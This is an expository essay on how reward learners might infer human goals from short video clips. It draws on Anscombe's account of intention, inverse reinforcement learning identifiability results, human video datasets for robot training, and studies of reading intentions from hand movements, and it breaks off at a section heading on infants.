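# Means and ends in short video clips: what reward learners can infer about human goals

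## Short clips, means and ends

In reward learning, a machine learning system infers what people want from records of what they do, and developers use the result as a goal for a robot or another program. Some of these records are videos. People film their own hands at home or at work, and developers cut the footage into clips of a few seconds to a few minutes. A clip usually shows someone partway through a longer activity, and the reason for what they are doing lies before the clip starts or after it ends.

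Suppose a twelve-second clip shows two hands dicing a peeled onion on a board and ends before the person does anything with the pieces. The person could be making soup for tonight, starting a meal for a guest who arrives tomorrow, or giving a cooking lesson to someone out of frame. They could also be a trainee practising knife skills, who may well throw the pieces away.

These purposes call for different kinds of help. A machine that finishes the onions in a food processor helps the soup maker but ruins the trainee's practice. The teacher cares mostly about whether the pupil has followed, and very little about the onion.

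### One action, several descriptions

The classic treatment of this problem is in *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In her example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump water into the cistern that supplies a house with drinking water. Somebody has poisoned the source. The people in the house are party chiefs who are exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner, who has calculated that better men will take power once the chiefs are dead, has told the pumper all this. Anscombe asks what the man at the pump is doing.

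The man in Anscombe's example is moving his arm, working the pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the inhabitants. Anscombe holds that these all describe one action. Many other descriptions are also true, such as that he is contracting certain muscles, casting a face-like shadow on a rockery, and beating out a rhythm with the clicks of the pump.

Anscombe sorts the descriptions by asking "why?", in the sense that asks for a person's reason for acting. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay from God and the Good Life at the University of Notre Dame, applies this question to the pumper. If asked why he is poisoning these people, he can answer that he wants to bring good men to power. If asked why he is tapping out a rhythm, he can only answer that he hadn't realised he was. The question then no longer applies, so he isn't tapping out the rhythm intentionally.

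The same question puts the remaining descriptions in order. He moves his arm because he is pumping, and he pumps because he is replenishing the supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* stresses that the man does one thing because he is doing another, not merely alongside it. Each description gives the intention with which he does what the previous one describes, and the last answers the question at any earlier point. "To poison them" is a true reply to both "why are you pumping?" and "why are you moving your arm?"

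In a clip of someone dicing an onion, the person is moving a knife, dicing the onion, making soup and preparing a meal for a guest. They are also tapping on a board, blunting the blade and making their own eyes sting, and the camera records the tapping as clearly as the diced onion. A system that learns from the clip therefore has to discard the side effects and then order what remains from means to ends, without being able to ask the cook.

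How bad is that? Anscombe considers a second pumper, who knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. His arm moves in the same way and the same people die. Yet his answer, on her account, is not one that makes the poisoning intentional. No recording of the arm, however sharp, could tell the two men apart. (She also asks whether a man can settle what he intends just by announcing it, so the pumper's word is not the end of the matter either.)

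Anscombe writes that what a man actually does is the first thing to look at in an inquiry into his intentions. She resists the conclusion that purposes are inside the head, out of reach of any camera. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, explains why this could work. On his reading, circumstances outside a movement may explain why a further description applies to it. In his example, typing also counts as preparing a handout for class in the right situation. Moving an arm counts as poisoning because there is poison in the water source and people are in the house.

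By the same reasoning, dicing an onion counts as making soup partly because of the stock on the stove and the recipe on the counter. Anybody in the kitchen could see these, but the clip doesn't show them. So the difficulty comes as much from what the clip leaves out as from having to infer what the person is thinking. A longer recording might show some of the missing circumstances, though it would not help much with the second pumper.

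Some of what a short clip leaves out has not happened yet. The entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), points out that the chain of "why?" can extend into the future, beyond anything the person can be described as doing now. Someone chopping an onion is already making soup, but is not yet cheering up the friend who comes tomorrow. The entry also notes that the chain reverses the order in which a person plans. The cook started with the guest, then decided on soup, then got to the onion, while a viewer of the clip has to start with the onion and work back to the guest.

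### Means, ends and levels

A **means**, or instrumental goal, is something a person brings about only because it helps them reach something else. An **end**, or terminal goal, is something a person wants for its own sake or, within one activity, the result they take the steps to reach. A **subgoal** is an intermediate state that a plan passes through on the way to an end. When someone makes soup, a bowl of diced onion is a subgoal, and chopping is the means of reaching it. A **goal hierarchy** orders a person's actions, steps and goals so that each lower item is for the sake of a higher one. It is Anscombe's series of descriptions, with the cutting motion at the bottom and the guest somewhere near the top.

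The word "only" in the first definition matters because some people find chopping soothing and would miss it if a machine did it for them. For them, chopping is a means to dinner and also, a little, an end, but a clip of them chopping looks like a clip of anyone else doing it.

The definition of an end has two parts because whether something is an end depends on the level at which we describe the activity. In an evening's cooking, chopping is a means and dinner is the end. Over the week, dinner may itself be a means of keeping up a friendship, and we can keep asking why. Aristotle argued that this chain must have a last member, but Anscombe criticised his proof.

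People who label video have to deal with this relativity. For *HD-EPIC* (2025), Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues had nine people record everything they did in their own kitchens for at least three days, and then divided each recipe into steps and the preparation for each step. For the step "chop tomato", the preparation is fetching the tomato, washing it and getting out the knife and board. For the step "add chopped onions and stir", the chopping is part of the preparation. Whether the same sort of cutting counts as a step or as preparation therefore depends on how somebody divided up the recipe, not on the hand movements.

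### Reward functions and the appeal of human video

A **reward function** is a rule that scores states or actions with numbers. Developers train an agent, such as the program that controls a robot, to make the total score as high as possible. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the total is usually

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where R is the reward function and γ is a number slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for a little less. The rule sets what the training aims at. If it scores finely diced onion, training favours whatever produces diced onion. If it scores hot soup on the table, the dice count only so far as they lead to soup.

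Writing such a rule by hand for a kitchen is hard, because the programmer has to decide things like how many points an agent should lose for slightly too much salt. A **reward learner** is a system that works out the reward function from data about behaviour, so no programmer has to write it.

*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) uses first-person videos of people doing one named task, such as "Open Microwave", to train a model that predicts how points on the relevant objects will move from one frame to the next. A robot then attempts the task, and at every step its reward is higher the more closely the direction in which the objects move matches the prediction. Starting from ten demonstrations on the robot itself, the method raised success on a task by over 30% in about an hour of practice.

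People rarely open a microwave just to have it open. This doesn't matter when a robot learns the skill from a clip of someone opening one, because the person who later tells the robot to open the microwave has a purpose for it. It becomes a problem when a system treats the same clip as evidence of what people want and then acts on it without being instructed to.

Researchers use video of people, even though robots have different bodies, mostly because there is so much of it. Robot recordings usually require teleoperation, in which a trained operator steers a real robot by remote control throughout the recording. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even a low-cost teleoperation station costs about $20,000, and that the world's public robot recordings total some 20,000 hours. HumanNet, a single collection of human video, holds a million hours. Human footage also covers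 far more kinds of rooms, objects and actions, and people can record it with an ordinary camera during their daily activities.

Human video can be better than robot data for training robots. Ma and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then gave both the same further training on a robot. The model that started with human video had a 24% lower error in predicting robot actions. *HumanEgo* (2026) also found an advantage for human video in a comparison on one task, serving bread. Using the same control method, the robot succeeded 95% of the time after training on 30 minutes of human video and 65% after 30 minutes of teleoperation data.

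Developers are already collecting human video and training models on it. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports that one model, Dyna-2, has trained on a million hours of it. 易 reports in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (2026) that Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, pays ordinary people to film themselves cooking and tidying, and that its founder put the total at 37.5 million uploaded videos in October 2026. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) describes the same kind of paid filming of household chores. A startup that hires gig workers to film such videos told Shao that its customers include three frontier AI labs (*In the Race for Robot Training Data*, 2026).

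Much of this footage is used to train models that predict images and movements without inferring what anyone wants, but reward learners use the same kind of recording.

### Two seconds and five hours

Preparing such footage tends to remove the things that would show what an action was for. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,124 hours of video collected from 12,227 people who wore a phone on their heads while they worked. A vision-language model, which takes images or video along with text and produces text, processes each recording, and the pipeline keeps only the stretches in which the hands perform the task the person had named. It cuts long stretches without hands and, to protect privacy, passages that show other people's faces or private text on documents and screens. The remaining episodes have a median length of 4.9 minutes, and each comes with a machine-written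 description of the work.

All of this makes sense if the aim is to teach a robot to use its hands. In the onion example, it would keep the chopping but might well leave out the pupil, the guest and the recipe on the phone.

The kitchen recordings of Perrett and colleagues give an idea of the distances involved, because the same footage carries labels at several levels.

| What the label covers | Average length |
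|---|---|
| One action | 2.0 seconds |
| Preparation for a recipe step | 54.5 seconds |
| One recipe step | 78.2 seconds |
| One continuous video | 15.9 minutes |
| One recipe, from preparation to serving | 4 hours 48 minutes |

The average recipe lasts as long as 8,640 average actions. The recipe figure is elapsed time, which includes periods when the cooks had left the kitchen and switched the camera off. A recipe spans 2.1 videos on average, which at the average video length is little more than half an hour of film. The longest recipe took two days and six hours, and a few like that pull up the mean. In Ego-Exo4D, an earlier collection, recipes average only 8.5 minutes, which is still about 250 times as long as a two-second action.

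Besides clip length, overlapping tasks can make goals hard to infer. Perrett and colleagues found that people often prepare several dishes at once, such as a salad or a dessert alongside the main course. Someone who watches two seconds of onion chopping may guess correctly that the onion is for dinner but not know which dish it is for.

A viewer can still guess what an onion is for without seeing five hours of cooking. Most chopped onions end up in a meal, so a learner that always guessed "meal" would often be right. But it would be wrong about the trainee and the teacher, and it could infer nothing about the guest. Can a system recover the purpose of the five hours from a two-second clip, and if not, what else does it need?

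## Why one clip fits many different ends

To get from behaviour to a purpose, a system needs an assumption about how purposes lead to behaviour. In **inverse reinforcement learning**, the learner treats the person as someone who acts to collect reward, though not perfectly, and looks for reward functions that would make the recorded actions likely. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to give every candidate reward function a probability, so that the learner doesn't have to settle on one. The AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, write the rule in a form that suits a clip:

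P(R | clip) ∝ P(R) × P(a₀ | s₀, R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

Here s₀, s₁ and so on are the states the person was in, and a₀, a₁ and so on are the actions they took. P(R), the prior, is the probability the learner assigns to the reward function R before it processes the clip. Each of the other factors is the probability that a person with reward function R would do what this person did at that moment. The sign ∝ means that the learner rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

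To fill in those factors, the learner needs a model of choice. A common one is the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the person can expect after taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over all the actions available to them. The number β sets how strongly they favor actions with higher Q. At β = 0 they pick at random, and when β is very large they almost always pick the best action.

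The formula takes states and actions as given, but a clip contains only frames. Steinhardt and Evans imagine footage of a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. If the learner uses an off-the-shelf program to recognise actions, the program's labels already determine whether the blow counts as a choice, and so as evidence of what the pilot values. Chopping an onion is more clearly a choice, so we can assume for now that the recognition works perfectly.

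### Two explanations for a chopped onion

Suppose a cook has a whole onion and can either chop it or leave it. Chopping the onion, putting the pieces in the pot and simmering them take one step each. The discount γ is 0.9. Under hypothesis M (means), the cook gets a reward of 1 for chopping the onion and nothing for anything else. Under hypothesis E (end), the cook gets a reward of 1/0.81, or about 1.23, only when the soup is ready, two steps after the chopping.

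Under M, chopping is worth 1 straight away. Under E it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1/0.81, which is also 1. Leaving the onion is worth 0 either way. With β = 3, both hypotheses give chopping the probability

e³ / (e³ + e⁰) = 20.09 / 21.09 = 0.953

The clip shows the cook chopping, so the learner multiplies both priors by 0.953 and rescales, which leaves them unchanged. If the learner gave E a probability of 70% before the clip, it still does afterwards. A thousand more clips of the same choice wouldn't help, because each one would multiply both probabilities by the same number.

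Many other ends also fit the clip. The chopping is equally consistent with preparing for a guest who arrives forty steps later, if the reward for that end is 1/0.9⁴⁰, or about 68. If a learner outputs a single purpose given this clip, that choice comes from its prior or a tie-breaking rule.

Some of those rules favor the means. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes a standard one, which picks the reward function that maximizes the margin by which the observed actions beat the alternatives, minus a penalty for the size of the rewards. Given only this clip, it would choose M, because M and E both give chopping a margin of 1 but E needs a larger reward. An end further in the future would need an even larger reward.

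Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, find a similar tendency in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods. In their analysis, these methods implicitly treat the probability of an action as depending only on its immediate reward, which amounts to assuming that the person is myopic. Under that assumption, a cook could only be chopping because the chopping itself is rewarding.

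### A tub on the counter

Now suppose a tub of ready-chopped onion is on the counter, and the cook must either chop or use the tub. Under M, using the tub earns nothing, because the reward is for chopping. Under E, using the tub is worth 0.9 × 1/0.81, or 1.11, because the soup is ready after one step instead of two.

| Kitchen | Hypothesis | Value of chopping | Value of the other option | Probability of chopping |
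|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tub | M | 1 | 0 (leave the onion) | 0.953 |
| No tub | E | 1 | 0 (leave the onion) | 0.953 |
| Tub | M | 1 | 0 (use the tub) | 0.953 |
| Tub | E | 1 | 1.11 (use the tub) | 0.417 |

The cook reaches for the tub with probability 0.047 under M and 0.583 under E, so seeing this favours E by about 12 to 1. A learner that started at even odds would then give E a probability of 92%. If the cook chops anyway, that favours M by only 2.3 to 1, because a cook who just wants soup will often pass up such a small saving. The evidence is weaker if people's choices are noisier. At β = 1, use of the tub favours E by only about 2 to 1.

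In general, a learner can tell a means from an end only when something else also leads to the end or when the means no longer does. If a friend turned up with a takeaway, for example, a cook who wanted dinner would probably put the knife down. Ordinary footage has few such moments because people mostly choose means that work. On a normal evening the cook needs chopped onion and chops an onion, and would do the same whether the goal was to chop onions or to have dinner.

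### Moving reward from the end to the means

The tie between M and E is an instance of something more general. Programmers often add rewards for intermediate progress to help an agent learn a long task, a practice called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing what the agent should do. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by the difference:

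R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best way to act stays the same whatever potentials the programmer picks, because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. So watching a perfectly rational person can't show whether their reward function is R or R′.

In the soup example, suppose the whole onion and the finished soup have a potential of 0, the chopped onion 1.11 and the onion in the pot 1.23. Under the reshaped version of E, the reward for chopping is 0.9 × 1.11 = 1. The reward for filling the pot is 0.9 × 1.23 − 1.11 = 0, and the reward for finishing the soup is 1.23 − 1.23 = 0. The rewards along this path are now the same as those of M, with all the reward on chopping instead of on the soup.

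The reshaped E and M still differ off the path. The reshaped E adds 1.11 for tipping the tub into the pot, since the onion gets there either way, and subtracts 1.11 if the cook abandons the chopped onion on the board. M does neither. An agent trained on the reshaped E therefore makes soup, while an agent trained on M chops the onion and gets no reward for continuing. Rewarding a step is harmless as long as the rest of the shaping comes with it, but a learner shown only the chopping has no evidence about the rest.

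### Watching the same person somewhere else

Amin and Singh ask how much of this ambiguity a learner could ever remove. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to the reward in every state, doesn't change how the person behaves in any environment, just as it makes no difference whether we count money in dollars or cents. They call this representational unidentifiability, and they include the reward function that gives every state the same reward, which fits any behaviour. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental unidentifiability. It arises because the person never faced a choice in the environment that would have told the remaining reward functions apart.

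Their example is a small grid with walls, in which an agent always takes a shortest route to a square x. The agent may find only x rewarding, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, y, and pass through y whenever it lies on a shortest route to x. With the walls as they are, both explanations fit every move. Once the experimenter rearranges the walls, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another arrangement, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y, which roughly shows how the two rewards compare. The chopped onion is like y, because the cook chops the onion whether or not they want chopped onion for itself.

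Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could rearrange the world at will would need few environments to infer a person's goals, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of states to find the person's best and worst. For every other state, the person then chooses between that state and a gamble that yields either the best or the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the person finds the two options about equally attractive.

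The paper treats such powers as unrealistic, so it also tests an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. The experiment used 100 random mazes one at a time, each with ten settings of the standard tie-breaking rule. Even the best single-maze attempt had an average error above 5, more than half the top reward, on the square it got most wrong.

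Cao and colleagues describe exactly what behaviour in a single environment leaves undetermined about a person's rewards. They assume that the person chooses by a rule closely related to softmax, and that the learner knows how likely the person is to take each action in every state, which is far more than a clip provides. Even so, whatever numbers the learner picks for how good each state is to be in, there is one reward function that fits both those numbers and the behaviour. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, there are 40 rewards to find, but the behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The ten missing numbers are how much each state is worth because of what comes later.

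According to Cao and colleagues, the basic difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning is separating immediate rewards from future ones. In a cooking clip, for example, a learner would have to tell whether the cook values chopped onion for itself or for the soup it will go into. They prove that a learner can recover the reward function, up to an added constant, if it observes behavior driven by the same reward function under two different discount rates or in two environments that differ enough.

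Another result applies to recordings of fixed length, but it requires a varied enough environment, and the learner must be given the value of the final state in advance. In a clip that ends with a bowl of diced onion, that value is what the learner has to infer.

A large collection of clips would add variety, since some kitchens will have a tub on the counter. But those kitchens mostly belong to different people, whose reward functions may differ, and the proofs require the reward function to stay the same from one environment to the next.

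### Many people for a moment

The first of Steinhardt and Evans's two arguments about long-term plans concerns this difficulty. Following one person for a long time helps to show what they are working towards. Economists call records that follow the same people over time panel data. Developers can more easily get many short snapshots of different people, known as repeated cross-sections, but econometricians have long found it difficult to infer anything about individuals from these.

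Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the problem with election polls. Suppose that Hillary Clinton gives a speech and her support rises by 2% in polls that question different people each time. Maybe 2% of people switched to her from Donald Trump, or maybe 6% switched to her and 4% switched from her to Trump. The polls would look the same in both cases. Similarly, two people doing different things in two clips may have different plans, or they may be at different stages of the same plan. Demographic information would help a learner compare similar people, though they doubt that it would be enough in general.

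Human video collections vary a lot in how much footage they have of each person. HubEgo-100K averages only about 50 minutes per person. HD-EPIC, which records people's cooking over days, is much closer to panel data but covers only nine people.

Steinhardt and Evans point out that services such as Facebook and Google follow the same users for years, but only online. Such a record might show a student reading course notes and Wikipedia most days. It is less likely to show the student taking the exam, passing the course and getting an internship because of it, so it mostly leaves out the ends that the reading served. A head-mounted camera that runs only during household tasks could leave a similar gap.

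### Ninety-nine boring days

Their second argument applies even when the recording is complete. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models this person as enjoying boring tasks will predict their behavior correctly 99% of the time. A system that models the goal and how the task leads to it could be right 100% of the time, but small errors in its model are enough to bring it below 99%, making it less accurate than the system with the wrong explanation.

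The same thing can happen when a system has to assign probabilities to its predictions. Suppose the "enjoys boring tasks" model gives the boring task 99% every day, and so gives what actually happens on day 100 only 1%. That last day lowers its total score (the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities) sharply, but a model with the right goal still scores lower if it gives each day's actual behaviour only 94%. It would need about 94.6% to tie. The longer the wait for the goal, the smaller the share of the data that distinguishes the two models.

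Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection to their own argument. In real life, the way a person does a boring task may reveal their goal. Someone studying for an exam rereads the hard chapters, which a person who just liked reading would have less reason to do. A model that includes the goal could predict such details, and so make better predictions than a model without it every day, not only on day 100.

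Steinhardt and Evans call this a reasonable objection and answer it with an example from language research. In linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, with phrases inside phrases. Many researchers expected models with such trees built in to predict the next word better than n-gram models, which look only at the last few words. The simpler models did better, or at least the tree models never caught on. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that the trees help only in uncommon cases, such as long or nested dependencies, and that the same could be true of plans.

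That reply shows that the right explanation can predict less accurately than a wrong one, but not how often this will happen with plans. Language models have improved greatly since then and now handle long, nested sentences well, still without built-in syntax trees. So a predictor can learn structure that nobody gave it, if that structure helps often enough in the training data. This condition is hard to meet with short clips, because a learner that never sees day 100 gains little from knowing about it.

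The mistake becomes visible when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the system that inferred that the person "enjoys boring tasks" predicts that they will keep doing them, just as M predicts with 95% confidence that the cook will ignore the tub. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that developers could identify the predictions most relevant to the reward function and focus on getting those right. The prediction about the tub would be one of them.

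### When the learner is wrong about the person

So far, the learner has had a correct model of how the cook chooses, with β = 3 and a discount of 0.9. Nobody has such a model of a real person. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model a learner can tolerate.

In their setting, a learner that uses the softmax rule with the wrong sharpness β still infers a reward function that correctly ranks all possible ways of behaving. Even if the softmax rule doesn't describe a person's choices, the learner identifies the best behaviour as long as the person is most likely to take the best action in each situation and has some chance of taking the others. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour isn't robust to such mismatches. These results hold for unlimited data, so they don't conflict with the tub example, where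 a single observation was much weaker evidence at β = 1 than at β = 3.

If the learner has the wrong discount rate or the wrong picture of what actions lead to, none of the standard models guarantees that the learned reward function recommends the right behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount rate doesn't guarantee a nearly correct result, though they had presumed in 2023 that it would lead to one. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all behaviour identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Two reward functions picked at random are usually about 0.5 apart. If the discount rate is even slightly wrong, the learner can't guarantee that its reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one.

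Their explanation uses three states, and it fits the kitchen with the tub if we merge filling the pot and simmering into one step. The cook can go from whole onion to chopped onion to soup, or straight from whole onion to soup. Suppose we use potential-based shaping again, this time to raise the reward for chopping by 0.9x and lower the reward for the step from chopped onion to soup by x. If the cook's discount is 0.9, the value of chopping changes by 0.9x − 0.9x = 0, so a learner that assumes 0.9 can't tell the old reward function from the new one. But if the cook's real discount is 0.89, the value of chopping changes by 0.9x − 0.89x = 0.01x. Since x can be any number, this change can be large enough to reverse the choice between knife and tub.

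If the original rewards are around 1, x has to be in the tens or hundreds for such a small error to matter much, and a sensible prior would give very little weight to a cook who gets +90 for chopping and −100 for soup. The theorem is about the worst case, and Skalse and Abate suggest a learner that favours simple reward functions may do better. But nobody knows people's discount rates to within 0.01, and published estimates vary fairly widely.

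Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which a wrong assumption about discounting misleads a learner even though none of the numbers are extreme. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and leaves it until the last day. After six days of delay, a learner that assumes she is rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about finishing. When she does the work on day nine, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly its starting point. They also tried a learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give extra weight to costs and pleasures that are close in time, and it never became confident that she didn't care.

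A learner can also be wrong about what the person knows. In another of their examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. If the learner assumes that people know everything relevant, it can't explain the trip by a wish for coffee, and may conclude that the person wanted a walk, mistaking a means for an end.

Developers could prevent some of these errors by restricting the reward functions the learner considers. Skalse and Abate mention that the discount rate does not affect the best behaviour when only a single transition, such as the one that finishes the soup, carries any reward. The restriction is safe only if the person has just one end, and it would exclude the goals of a cook who wants the soup and also likes chopping.

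## What people can tell from a brief movement

In the soup example, chopping an onion was a single action, the same whatever the cook had in mind. A video also shows how the cook grips the knife and how fast the blade comes down. A trainee practising knife skills might cut more slowly and evenly than someone who just wants soup. If so, the movement would be evidence of the purpose, and a learner that reduces the clip to the word "chop" would lose that evidence.

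A well-known thought experiment suggests that a movement alone doesn't show the person's purpose. It comes from Jacob and Jeannerod's *The motor theory of social cognition* (2005), which criticises the idea that we understand other people by internally rehearsing the movements we see them make. Jacob retells it in *What do mirror neurons contribute to human social cognition?* Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde are the same man. As Jekyll, he is a renowned surgeon who removes the appendixes of anaesthetised patients. As Hyde, he is a sadist who makes exactly the same hand movements on victims who are paralysed but awake. Someone who saw only the hand and the scalpel couldn't tell whether he was trying to heal the person or hurt them.

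Jacob also gives the more ordinary example of a finger pressing a light switch, where the same movement turns the light on or off depending on whether it was already on.

But we have only assumed that Jekyll and Hyde move in exactly the same way. In *Intentions in the brain*, Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2015) argue that real people's intentions shape how they move, and that an observer could recognise Hyde from the way he reached for the scalpel, even in an operating theatre.

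### Hands prepare for the next act

People move their hands differently depending on what they are going to do next. *The visible face of intention*, a 2014 review, traces this finding to an experiment in which people grasped a disk and then either fitted it carefully into place or threw it. They spent longer slowing down as they reached for the disk when they were going to fit it. Ansuini and colleagues asked people to grasp a bottle and then pour from it, move it, throw it or pass it to someone. Those about to pour stretched their middle and ring fingers more than the others did.

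The difference appears even when the two movements follow almost the same path. In *On the Evolution of Handedness* (2013), people picked up pieces of food and either ate them or put them in a bib just below the chin. They opened their hand less widely when reaching for food they were going to eat. This happened with all three sizes of food and in every participant, but only with the right hand.

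So a recording can contain information about the next act before that act begins. How much of it can anyone use?

### One second of reaching for a bottle

In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (2016), Cavallo, Koul and colleagues measured both the information in a movement and people's ability to see it. They filmed 17 people reaching for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a glass. Nine infrared cameras tracked markers on the hand, and the researchers used the tracking data to compute 16 measures, such as wrist height and the distance between thumb and index finger. Using only these measures, a statistical classifier identified 92.3% of the movements correctly.

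The researchers then showed ordinary video of the same movements to new people, who chose between "drink" and "pour". The clips lasted about a second and stopped when the fingers touched the bottle. In the first experiment, observers saw the 100 grasps most typical of each purpose (50 of each) and did somewhat better than chance. In the second, a new group saw all 256 grasps from half of the recordings, typical or not, and did no better than chance.

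For a third experiment, Cavallo and colleagues fitted a model to the answers from the first to find out what observers had relied on. Wrist height late in the reach mattered most. People tended to answer "pour" when the wrist was low and "drink" when it was high. The researchers then used the model to pick, from the other half of the recordings, the 100 grasps that observers should find easiest. A new group got about two thirds of them right. In the brain-imaging study *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* (2018), observers did slightly better on the same choice, with 74% correct for drinking and 73% for pouring.

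People can therefore tell the goal of a grasp that clearly shows the cues they rely on, but many natural grasps don't. *Doing It Your Way* (2016) found that some people's personal styles of grasping to pour were harder for observers to read than others.

In a study described by Ansuini and colleagues, Naish and colleagues (2013) had people watch clips of someone picking something up either to eat it or to put it down. The researchers adjusted how much of the movement each participant saw based on whether their previous answer was right, which let them find the point at which people could tell the two actions apart. Participants needed to see part of what happened after the grasp. Ansuini and colleagues object that the researchers hadn't chosen the clips by measuring the movements in them, so the reaches may not have differed enough for anyone to notice.

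Naish and colleagues also varied the camera angle. Their observers were most accurate when they saw the movement from the front, less accurate from the side and least accurate from above, according to *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* (Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius, 2021). Of the three views, the one from above is closest to what a head-mounted camera records.

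Rutkowska and colleagues wanted clips that looked more like everyday life. They filmed four actors across a table, each picking up one of four different cups either to drink or to move it elsewhere. The clips showed the whole upper body, but the actors wore hats that hid their eyes, because a glance at an empty spot on the table would have revealed their intention. After a first experiment with ambiguous results, the researchers preregistered a larger one and told participants to watch the arm and hand.

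| Study and clips | Choice | Observers | Result (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavallo and colleagues, 100 typical grasps | Drink or pour | 18 | 61% on a score based on answers and confidence |
| Cavallo and colleagues, all 256 grasps | Drink or pour | 17 | 52% correct |
| Cavallo and colleagues, 100 grasps chosen as easy | Drink or pour | 17 | 68% correct |
| Rutkowska and colleagues, in the laboratory | Drink or move | 30 | 51% correct (median) |
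| Rutkowska and colleagues, online | Drink or move | 49 | 47% correct |

The 61% in the first row is the chance that an observer leaned more towards "drink" for a randomly chosen drinking grasp than for a randomly chosen pouring grasp. In the last row, the data were 25 times as probable under the hypothesis that people did no better than chance as under the hypothesis that they did better. The average of 47% is slightly lower than guessing would normally produce, so some observers may have relied on a misleading cue.

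Rutkowska and colleagues didn't measure the movements, so they couldn't tell whether their observers missed the information or the movements didn't contain it. The grasps of Cavallo's bottle did contain it. If the classifier was equally accurate on both kinds of grasp, its output shifts the odds between drinking and pouring by about 12 to 1, as much as reaching for the tub did in the soup example. The judgment of a person who watched the full range of grasps shifts the odds by less than 1.1 to 1.

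A machine could therefore infer more from a movement than people do, but 92.3% is a generous estimate of how well a reward learner would do with a clip of a stranger's kitchen. The classifier had several advantages that the learner would lack. It had precise measurements from nine cameras, whereas a video learner has to estimate the hand's position from the picture. It also had only two purposes to choose from, and it was trained on similar movements labelled with the correct purpose, probably including others by the same people.

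### The same cup before and after tea

People rarely have to guess someone's goal from a hand alone. In *Grasping the Intentions of Others with One's Own Mirror Neuron System*, Iacoboni, Molnar-Szakacs and colleagues (2005) showed 23 people clips of a hand grasping a cup against an empty background, on a table set for tea with a teapot, cookies and a jar, or on a table after tea was over. Other clips showed the scenes without a hand.

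In both scenes, the hand took the cup by the handle in half of the grasps and by the body in the other half, so viewers couldn't tell from the grip why the hand was taking the cup. Yet when the researchers asked afterwards, all the participants said the hand was reaching for a drink in the scene before tea and clearing up in the scene after tea.

Participants watched the clips in a brain scanner. The researchers focused on areas thought to contain mirror neurons, cells first found in monkeys that fire both when the animal acts and when it sees another do the same. One such area, in the right frontal lobe, was more active when people saw a grasp within a scene than when they saw the grasp or the scene alone. It also responded more strongly to a grasp in the before-tea scene than in the after-tea scene, but its responses to the two scenes did not reliably differ when no hand was shown. Iacoboni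 and colleagues concluded that the area codes why someone acts, as well as what they do.

Jacob objects that this is a correlation. People may have worked out the purpose from the teapot and the crumbs using other parts of the brain, and the frontal area may have responded to the result. He adds that the area responded more strongly to drinking, whereas participants could report the intention to clean up just as easily, so the area can't account for the whole ability. In *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding*, the psychologist Hickok goes further and argues that no monkey experiment has directly tested whether mirror neurons provide understanding, and that the human evidence is strongly against it.

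The researchers suggest that the extra activity comes from neurons that code the acts most likely to follow the grasp in that setting, such as bringing the cup to the mouth. Even on that interpretation, the "why" in this experiment is only a prediction of the next movement, which would be the same for someone who was thirsty and someone who was being polite to a host.

The experiment gives good evidence that surroundings can suggest a purpose when the movement can't. It doesn't test whether the suggestion is right, because the researchers staged both scenes and there was no real tea drinker whose intention the participants could get wrong. The suggestion could be wrong, since someone who picks up a cup after tea may want to finish what is in it.

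### What infants take to be a means

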